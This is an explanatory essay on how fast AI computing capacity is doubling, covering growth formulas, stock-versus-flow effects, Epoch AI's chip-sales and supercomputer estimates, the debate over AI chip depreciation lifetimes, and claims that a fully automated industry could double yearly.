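# How AI compute doubling times compare with historical growth rates and energy payback periods

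## Doubling times and the two claims to be judged

A doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Biologists use it for bacteria and economists for national income. In recent years, forecasters have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) hardware, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train AI models and answer users' requests. A doubling time means little unless we know what is doubling, and statements about AI hardware often leave that out.

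Two claims about yearly doubling need judging. Claim A is that the world's AI computing capacity will keep doubling at least once a year for ten years. Claim B is that a fully automated industry, in which machines do all the work, including building new machines, could double itself every year. Claim A extends a measurable trend. Nobody has built the industry that claim B describes, so its support has to come from calculation.

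### Who makes such claims, and why the speed matters

Claims like A come mostly from company executives. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2026. He expected the amount to triple roughly every year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Amin Vahdat, who leads AI infrastructure at Google, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months, for a thousandfold increase in four to five years, according to *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly gave employees a target of 250 gigawatts by 2033. That is about a third of peak demand on the US grid (Denning, 2025, *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*). In a memo to investors reviewed by Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights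 Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI plans a more modest 30 gigawatts by 2030.

None of these statements is quite the same as claim A. Some concern a single company, and Amodei's covers only a few years and is in gigawatts instead of computing power. He also argued that the size of the economy will cap computing once computing makes up most of what the economy produces.

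Claim B comes from researchers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and treats a doubling of the effective "robot population" within months as a serious possibility. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doublings.

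Forecasters care how fast computing power grows because other forecasts depend on it. One measure of AI ability is the "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent can finish with a given reliability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this length as depending on the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Improving the algorithms takes experiments, which also use computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms, which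 rules out AI researchers speeding up the work by themselves. The paper calls this assumption contestable.

The speed of growth also determines how long rivals have to react to each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the country that is behind secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more hardware. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism is general. For industry, Binder notes that in an economy doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

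### The formulas

Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and grows steadily at the continuous rate g per year. After t years it has reached

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

The doubling time T is the value of t at which e^(gt) equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

The annual multiplier m is the factor by which the quantity grows in one year. It equals e^g, and putting ln 2 / T in place of g turns this into

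m = 2^(1/T), with T in years.

| Annual multiplier m | Growth per year | Continuous rate g (per year) | Doubling time T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 400% | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 3.3× | 230% | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 150% | 0.92 | 9 months |
| 2× | 100% | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 1.5× | 50% | 0.41 | about 20 months |

A tripling is growth of 200%, since the original amount does not count as growth. Amodei treated it as 300% in conversation when he compared computing power "growing 3x a year" with an economy that would not "grow 300% a year", though his argument still holds after the correction. The investor's rule of thumb, which divides 70 by the percentage growth to get a doubling time, is also inaccurate for growth this fast. For growth of 100% a year, it gives 8.4 months instead of 12. Gan's rate of ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116, looks small because it is a rate per month, but it amounts to a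 fourfold increase each year.

If a quantity grows from x₀ to x₁ in t years, its doubling time is t · ln 2 / ln(x₁/x₀). Doubling times let us compare targets that executives state in different ways. Google's thousandfold increase in "four to five years" is ten doublings, which means one every six months over five years, or slightly faster over four. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to a company figure cited in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Reaching 250 gigawatts by the end of 2033 would take seven doublings in eight years, or one every 14 months. Altman's target therefore implies doubling less than half as often as Vahdat's, although it sounds far more extravagant.

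The formula gives a doubling time for any two readings, whether or not growth between them was steady. The result summarizes the past interval as a whole and doesn't show how growth varied within it.

### What "AI hardware is doubling" can mean

Computing power, or compute, is measured in operations per second for a machine and in total operations for a training run. AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. People use "AI hardware growth" to mean at least seven different quantities.

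| Quantity | Typical unit | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of computing power | H100-equivalents in use worldwide | More chips, faster chips |
| Flow of new chips | H100-equivalents sold per quarter | Larger production, faster chips |
| Largest single site | H100-equivalents in one data centre | Bigger buildings, or moving more of the world's chips into one place |
| Compute of one training run | Total operations | More chips, faster chips, longer runs |
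| Performance per chip | Operations per second per chip | Better or physically larger chips |
| Performance per dollar (price-performance) | Operations per second per dollar | Better designs, cheaper manufacturing, lower profit margins |
| Power drawn | Gigawatts | More chips, or chips that each use more electricity |

Several of these quantities are products of others, and when quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. Computing power, for example, is the number of chips times the performance of each. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an example from 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in units, but their computing power doubled because a shift to stronger chips contributed a further factor of about 1.2. Epoch AI also found that, in the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, performance grew 2.5 times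 a year while power requirements and hardware costs each doubled, so performance per watt and per dollar each grew about 1.25 times a year. A forecast in gigawatts therefore understates the growth of computing power, and assuming that power supply must grow as fast as computing power overstates the number of power stations needed.

A single data centre or company can increase its computing power faster than the world total for a while. Since August 2024 the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and some of that growth could happen without any increase in the world's stock of chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their growth has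 to slow to the world's rate or raise that rate. A company's doubling time is therefore poor evidence for claim A, which concerns the world total.

Some measures also include software. Vahdat wants to double serving capacity, the ability to answer users' requests, every six months, and a company could do that without installing more chips. A Google spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Google was raising its serving capacity through software and model optimisations as well as hardware and new investment.

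### Stock and flow

The stock is everything that exists at a given moment, such as all AI chips in use. The flow is the amount added over a period, such as the chips sold this quarter. If the flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the stock grows at the same rate, because each year's additions make up a constant share of the total. If the flow's growth rate changes, the two rates diverge.

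In the first of two hypothetical cases, the flow has always doubled each year and is 1 unit in year 0. Earlier years supplied a half, a quarter and so on, so the stock at the end of year 0 is 2. In the second case, the flow jumps sixfold in year 1 and doubles every year afterwards. No chips retire in either case.

| Year | Flow, steady | Stock, steady | Flow, with surge | Stock, with surge | Growth of stock, with surge |
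|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4× |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 2.5× |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 44 | 2.2× |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 92 | 2.1× |

In the steady case, the flow and the stock both double each year. After the surge, the flow doubles each year, but the stock grows 2.5 times in year 2 and is still growing faster than the flow in year 4. An analyst who averaged the flow's growth over all four years would report 2.6 times a year, although the flow didn't grow at that rate in any of them.

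AI chips have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that sales of new computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5 times a year from 2024 on. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted a single trend line to quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025, including the surge, and presented the result, 3.3 times a year, as the growth of total computing capacity. That figure is the growth rate of sales (the flow), not of total capacity (the stock). For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7 times, a gap in the direction the table implies.

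The stock's growth rate over a year is that year's flow divided by the stock at the start, minus the share that retires. To double the stock in a year, the industry must add as much as it had in service at the start and also replace whatever retires. The stock can keep growing even after the flow stops growing. If the steady flow in the table stayed at 4 after year 2, the stock would still rise from 8 to 12 and then to 16, growing by half and then by a third.

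Under steady growth, a fixed delay between sale and use reduces the amount of running compute but doesn't change its doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Only 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

### Comparing a total with a quality

The most common mistake with these numbers is to compare growth in total computing power with improvement in a single chip. Moore's law, the usual yardstick, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, for most of its history about two years. Training compute for the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), doubling about every six months. Most of that growth came from larger supercomputers, so it largely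 reflects how many chips companies bought and doesn't show that AI hardware improves four times as fast as Moore's law.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave Stanford students a variant, which appears in The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*. He told them that Nvidia had achieved a 50-fold speed-up in two years, where Moore's law would have given a factor of 2. The 50 refers to text generation on a system of 72 linked chips, and the 2 refers to transistors on one chip. PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* reported Huang's older hope of speeding AI up a million times in ten years, which works out to a doubling every six months. He expected that gain from new chips, systems, algorithms and models together, and no single piece of hardware has that doubling time.

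Moore's law is more fairly compared with another quality, such as the performance per dollar of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that this has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. Totals and qualities do influence each other. For example, under an experience curve, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

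### Growth from outside and growth from within

AI computing capacity can double quickly because the rest of the economy pays for it and supplies the chips, buildings and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the number of robots could also grow faster at first than their own earnings could fund, as outside investors rushed in. An industry that fits claim B gets no outside help and must build each copy of itself from its own output. How fast it grows depends on its payback time, which is how long equipment must run to return what went into making it, measured in energy (energy payback time) or in output (capital payback time).

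Payback times, like doubling times, depend on what they cover. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. That figure measures the financial return on the robot alone, valuing its work at a human wage. A self-copying industry must also reproduce the mines, factories and power plants that the robot depends on, and Binder estimates that the whole system would take about a year to double.

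## Working out what doubling every year implies

A quantity that doubles every year grows by about 6% a month, since 2^(1/12) is about 1.06. It is 32 times as large after five years and 1,024 times as large after ten. Under claim A, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 20 billion by the end of 2035. That would take far fewer than 20 billion chips, because later chips are faster. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, buyers would still have to spend about 34% more each year to keep the computing power of new chips doubling annually. Over ten years, annual spending would rise 19-fold.

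### The age of the equipment

Since doubling a stock in a year takes as much new equipment as was in use at the start, half the stock at the end of the year is less than a year old if nothing retires. For other ages, note that the equipment older than a years is simply whatever existed a years ago. At the continuous growth rate g, that was a fraction e^(−ga) of today's stock, so

share of the stock younger than a years = 1 − e^(−ga)

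If the stock of AI compute doubles every year, 75% of it is under two years old and 97% is under five. Its mean age is the integral of e^(−ga) over all ages a, where g = ln 2 is the continuous growth rate. This equals 1/g, or 1.44 years.

The world's stock of AI chips is younger still. Epoch AI estimated that it tripled in 2025, which means about two-thirds of it was under a year old at the end of the year. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the latest yearly growth at 2.6 times, which lowers the share to about 62%.

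Old equipment becomes a very small share of total computing power even if all of it still works. According to quarterly estimates by Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100 chips, the predecessor to the H100, in 2022 and 2023. Together they supply as much computing power as about 280,000 H100s, or 1.4% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Retirements only modestly reduce a stock that doubles every year. If every chip leaves service at age L, the stock is smaller by the fraction e^(−gL) than it would be without retirements. With yearly doubling, that fraction is 1/64 for a six-year life and 1/8 for a three-year life. Halving chip life from six years to three would leave the stock about 11% smaller. The stock could still double every year, but each year's production would have to exceed the stock at the start of that year by 14% instead of 1.6%.

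### What a delay or a lead is worth

If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, it quadruples during a two-year construction project. A data centre that would have held 1% of that capacity when its owners approved the plans would hold 0.25% when it opens. This is roughly the case for gigawatt-scale data centres, which Epoch AI estimates take 2.1 years to build.

The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre grows faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a builder who hopes to hold the record in 2.1 years has to plan a site with 12 times the capacity of today's largest. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but on this trend the record would be about 6 million by then, up from 1.5 million in November 2026.

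If capacity doubles every T years, a lead of t years multiplies it by 2^(t/T). With yearly doubling, a six-month lead multiplies capacity by 1.4. A company that loses six months has 29% less capacity at every later date than it would have had, but it reaches each level only six months late. Both descriptions are correct, so an advocate can make the delay sound large or small by choosing between them.

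The formula also works in reverse. With a doubling time of T, growing by a factor of k takes T · log₂ k. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site. Horinger would have to grow by a factor of about 14 to reach Colossus 2's present size, which would take 3.8 years if it doubled every year. If Colossus 2 also doubled every year, Horinger would never catch up. Even if Horinger doubled every nine months and Colossus 2 every twelve, catching up would take 11.5 years.

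Ten times more of a limiting resource allows only log₂ 10, or 3.3, more years of yearly doubling. If an industry uses 3% of the electricity available to it and its use doubles every year, it will need all of it in about five years. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, an otherwise automated economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and that by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. With yearly doubling, they would have 4.3 years to do it.

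### How sensitive forecasts are to the doubling time

A forecast of when growth will reach a limit is much more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to an error in the size of the limit, because even a large error in the limit moves the date by only a few years.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 10 years | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 100× | about 10,000× | 3.75 years |
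| 12 months | 2× | 32× | 1,024× | 5 years |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× | 32× | 10 years |

Forecasts based on nine-month and 24-month doubling times differ by a factor of less than two after one year, but by a factor of 18 after five. In general, a small percentage error in the doubling time T produces a percentage error in the growth forecast over time t that is 0.69 · t/T times as large. For five years of yearly doubling, this multiplier is about 3.5. If doubling takes 10% longer than expected (13.2 months), growth is 23-fold instead of 32-fold over five years, and about 545-fold instead of 1,024-fold over ten.

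Published estimates of growth in AI chip sales already differ by more than this. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3 times a year compounds to about 390-fold growth in five years, and its newer estimate of 2.5 times compounds to about 98-fold. Errors in the doubling time affect projected dates less than projected sizes. The time needed to reach a given size is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% error moves a date five years away by only six months.

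### Why long-lived equipment loses its appeal

Most investors learned their habits in economies that grow by 2–3% a year, where the same calculations give very different answers.

| | Doubling every year | Growing 3% a year | Growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 year | 23 years | 35 years |
| Growth in ten years | 1,024× | 1.34× | 1.22× |
| Share of stock under a year old, with no retirements | 50% | 3% | 2% |
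| Value of a two-year lead | 4× | 1.06× | 1.04× |
| Time bought by ten times more of a limiting resource | 3.3 years | 78 years | 116 years |

In a slowly growing economy, a factory that opens two years late has lost little, and it can earn money for decades. Fast growth makes distant earnings less valuable. Suppose an industry can reinvest its output and grow at the continuous rate g. A unit of output that arrives in a years is then worth only e^(−ga) units today, because today's output could have multiplied in the meantime. A machine that produces one unit a year for L years is worth

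(1 − e^(−gL)) / g

With yearly doubling, this comes to 1.26 units for a machine that lasts three years, 1.42 for one that lasts six, and 1.44 for one that lasts forever. A buyer should pay at most 12.5% more for the six-year machine than for the three-year machine. If reinvestment returned only 5% a year, the six-year machine would be worth 86% more. An industry like the one in claim B would therefore favour cheap equipment that wears out quickly.

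AI companies raise money at more ordinary rates of return, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly. For them, an old chip loses value mainly because better chips come out. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, buying the same computing power costs 30% of the original price after three years and 9% after six. The actual decline is less smooth. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Demand helps old chips hold their value, because they keep earning money for as long as customers want more computing power than chipmakers can deliver.

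### The dispute over how long AI chips last

The conflict between better chips and growing demand became a public argument about accounting in late 2025. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life, which is called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming the longer life raises reported profits, even though the chip and its price are the same.

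Large technology companies steadily lengthened the useful lives they assumed for servers between 2020 and 2024, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that these rose from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the long assumed lives a common form of fraud. He estimated that they would lead the industry to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

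Burry bases his case on Nvidia now releasing a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, each of which makes earlier ones less competitive. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) put the true economic life of an AI chip at one or two years. DSHR's Blog (2025) reported that even Jensen Huang had said of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

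Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University added evidence from rental prices in CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). H100 rents had fallen by 70% from their peak of over $8 an hour, and by mid-December 2025 they were about $2.10. Kshirsagar also argued that limited electricity could make a chip not worth running before it breaks. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, an old chip uses electricity that could earn several times the revenue in a newer one. He also doubted that there were enough buyers for used chips, given that Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of new data centre equipment a year.

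Evidence suggests that GPUs are slow to wear out physically. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that cloud companies retired three older Nvidia chip models seven to nine years after launch, but not because the chips had stopped working. On the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, operators replaced fewer than 1% of A100s and H100s per year, though that rate is based on only six failed cards, and the H100s had been observed for less than five months.

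Old chips also stay useful for demanding work longer than the critics' one or two years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For five recent designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip can then move to easier work. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a chip trains models for two years, handles users' requests for two more, and runs batch jobs that can wait for its last two.

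Growth helps this cascade by keeping old chips a small share of the stock. With yearly doubling and a six-year life, chips in their last two years make up only 5% of total computing power, compared with a third if sales were constant. This weakens Kshirsagar's point about the lack of buyers. The chips now reaching old age were bought when sales were far smaller, so comparing the number of buyers with today's sales exaggerates the problem for as long as growth lasts.

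Rents have since risen, which weakens the critics' case. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it sees prices that outsiders don't, but it also has a commercial interest in the market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in October 2026, when the first H100s were about four years old. These prices are hard to reconcile with an economic life of one or two years.

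The six-year figure is less certain, because high rents partly reflect a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Nvidia expects supply to remain tight at least through its 2028 fiscal year. But *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) points out that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones. Most of the chips on companies' books are also too new to have been tested at the ages in dispute.

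The accounting could also mislead investors even if the assumed lives are correct. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, so spreading its cost evenly over six years overstates profits in the first few. Cooper finds the assumed lives reasonable, since each company sets them according to its own replacement plans and must report a loss if it retires equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

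### Growth curves bend

All of these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but growth in AI chip sales has slowed since the surge of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume.

A growth rate does not show when growth will stop. In a logistic curve, a standard model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose a quantity starts out doubling every year. By the time it reaches 10% of its ceiling, its doubling time has risen only from 12 months to about 13, which is easy to miss in noisy sales data. Just over three years later, it reaches half the ceiling, and its growth rate is half what it was at the start.

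The lifetime of chips would matter far more after such a slowdown than during rapid growth. If production held steady after years of yearly doubling, the stock of chips would keep growing until retirements matched production. With a six-year chip life, the stock would level off at 4.2 times its size when production stopped growing, and with a three-year life, at 2.4 times.

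## Measuring how fast AI compute is doubling

Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the world's AI compute from company accounts. Several steps in this estimate can distort the growth rate.

### From company accounts to a growth rate

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is the largest seller, and its sales are the easiest to estimate because it reports its revenue from AI computing equipment every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the revenue from each chip model by its average price. Nvidia's comments to investors show roughly how much revenue came from each model, and press and analyst reports suggest the average prices.

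In the fiscal year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If about 80% of it came from Hopper chips at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's full calculation, done quarter by quarter, gives 2.7 million for the 2024 calendar year.

The other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPU chips from Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's statements to estimate Google's spending, then divides that by an estimated price per chip to get the number of chips. It bases the price on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

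Epoch AI then converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by the H100's. It uses the speed for 8-bit operations, low-precision arithmetic now common in AI. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The last step is to calculate a growth rate from the quarterly totals. If sales grow by a constant percentage, their natural logarithm rises along a straight line whose slope is the continuous growth rate, g. Analysts estimate g by fitting a line to the logarithms of the totals, a method called log-linear regression. A slope of 1.19 per year, for example, means that sales multiply by e^1.19, or about 3.3, each year.

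Jensen Huang provided a rare check on these estimates when he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

### Which errors change the growth rate

An error of the same proportion in every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate. If every total were 30% too low, the fitted line would be lower on the graph but have the same slope. This matters because the totals are rough, with Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly spanning a factor of about two.

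Errors that vary over time do change the slope of the trend line. Compared with Huang's numbers, Epoch AI counted slightly too many older chips and about 15% too few newer ones, which would make growth look slower than it was. A revision in January 2026 corrected a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, because Google appeared to have moved to faster chips sooner than in the old model.

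A large correction to one supplier's chip count may barely change the estimate of the world's total AI compute. In March 2026, Epoch AI used new disclosures from Amazon to cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the cut lowered the world total by only about 4%.

Adding companies to the data can be mistaken for growth in sales. The estimates for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in 2024, two years after those for Nvidia. Epoch AI expected this to have a minimal effect because it estimated that the three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its quarterly table, they supplied about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year. Total sales in the table grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Counting only Nvidia and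 Google lowers the factor to 3.7.

The estimated growth rate also depends on whether the last quarter of 2025 is included. Epoch AI had only about a month of Nvidia and Google sales for that quarter, the final one in the table. A line fitted to the 15 earlier quarters gives growth of 3.9 times a year. Adding the partial quarter lowers this to 3.4, close to the 3.3 that Epoch AI published.

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The interval reflects how widely the quarterly totals scatter around the trend line, and it assumes steady growth throughout. The newer estimate of 2.5, for the period since 2024, falls below the interval because the older estimate also includes the surge of 2023.

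### The measurements in 2026

Epoch AI's figures cover several different quantities. Where Epoch AI published only a growth rate or only a doubling time, we calculated the other using the formulas given earlier.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6× | about 5 months |
| New computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
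| "Total capacity", fitted to quarterly sales | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Stock of computing power (all chips sold to date) | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | about 9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest data centre, by power capacity | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
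| Capacity to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |

The 3.3 and the 2.6 differ partly because the 3.3 is the growth rate of sales, not of the stock. But the stock's growth has also slowed. Adding up the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in early 2026 gives about 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2024 and 16.5 million by September 2025, so the stock also grew 3.3-fold that year, by coincidence. If sales then grew 2.5-fold in the following year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold. This is close to the 2.6 that Epoch AI found for the year to mid-2026, so the fading of the 2023 surge explains most of the slowdown.

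Claim A requires the stock of AI compute to double each year, and it is currently growing faster than that. Chips sold in the latest year make up about 62% of the stock. Ignoring retirements, the stock would therefore double again next year even if sales growth slowed sharply, to 1.6-fold. For the stock to keep doubling after that, sales would have to double every year too.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the H100-equivalent, which measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Counting H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate how many AI agents the world can run.

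The data-centre figures are based on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Current plans imply that compute at the largest site will grow more slowly. If Meta's Hyperion opens on schedule and no other site exceeds it, compute at the largest site will double about every 11 months between November 2026 and January 2028. Companies may still announce larger sites, so growth could be faster.

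### More chips and better chips

A system's computing power can grow because companies buy more chips or better ones. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues measured the two separately. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources, and found 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They included only systems that occupied a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

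The team then fitted trends to 57 well-documented systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating.

| Property of leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations per second) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | about a year |
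| Power required | 2.0× | about a year |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 28 months |

The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× per year. Multiplied together, they give 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, which matches the growth in total performance after rounding. Each contributed about half of that growth. Each doubled about every 18 months, so total performance doubled about every nine months.

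Performance per chip grew faster in leading supercomputers than in AI chips generally, probably because these supercomputers use the best chips available. Across all AI chips, 16-bit performance improved by a factor of about 1.38 a year. Company-owned systems also grew faster than public ones, by a factor of 2.7 a year compared with 1.9.

Performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, slightly more than the 1.25 calculated earlier from performance and power. The team fitted each trend separately and without complete data on every system, so the rates don't have to agree exactly. Epoch AI's newer data-centre records imply a similar improvement in efficiency. If computing power doubles every seven months and power capacity every ten, computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

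The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, partly because companies keep many systems private. Coverage is better for the largest systems, and the dataset includes about half of those used in the 25 largest known training runs. Missing systems would bias the growth rate mainly if the dataset covered a larger share of systems in some years than in others. The team found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and it couldn't tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether it had missed others.

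This uncertainty about the early years affects the measured doubling time. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and over 50 times Summit's performance. Between these two systems, performance doubled only about every 13 months. The fitted trend is faster because it uses all 57 systems, and Summit was far ahead of most other leading systems of its time.

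*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that, if the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Performance has since grown faster than the trend. Extrapolating the trend from Colossus gives a system of about 0.9 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, but Colossus 2 already had 1.5 million by then.

Whether growth comes from more chips or better ones can depend on what counts as a chip. According to Epoch AI's table, Nvidia sold about 3% fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but they had 2.9 times as much combined computing power. Counted by chip, all the growth seems to have come from better chips. Counted by die, the separate piece of silicon that carries the circuits, it came from both, because each Blackwell chip contains two dies and each Hopper has one. Nvidia sold 1.8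 times as many dies, and the average die was 1.6 times as fast.

### How the estimate for training compute changed

Researchers have measured the compute used in individual training runs for longer than they have measured chip sales. Their estimates of the doubling time for training compute range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

| Estimate | Models included | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
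| OpenAI (2018) | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov (2021) | The same, plus seven newer ones | 2018 to 2020 | Over 2 years |
| Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* | 72 regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months |
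| Epoch AI (2026) | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months |

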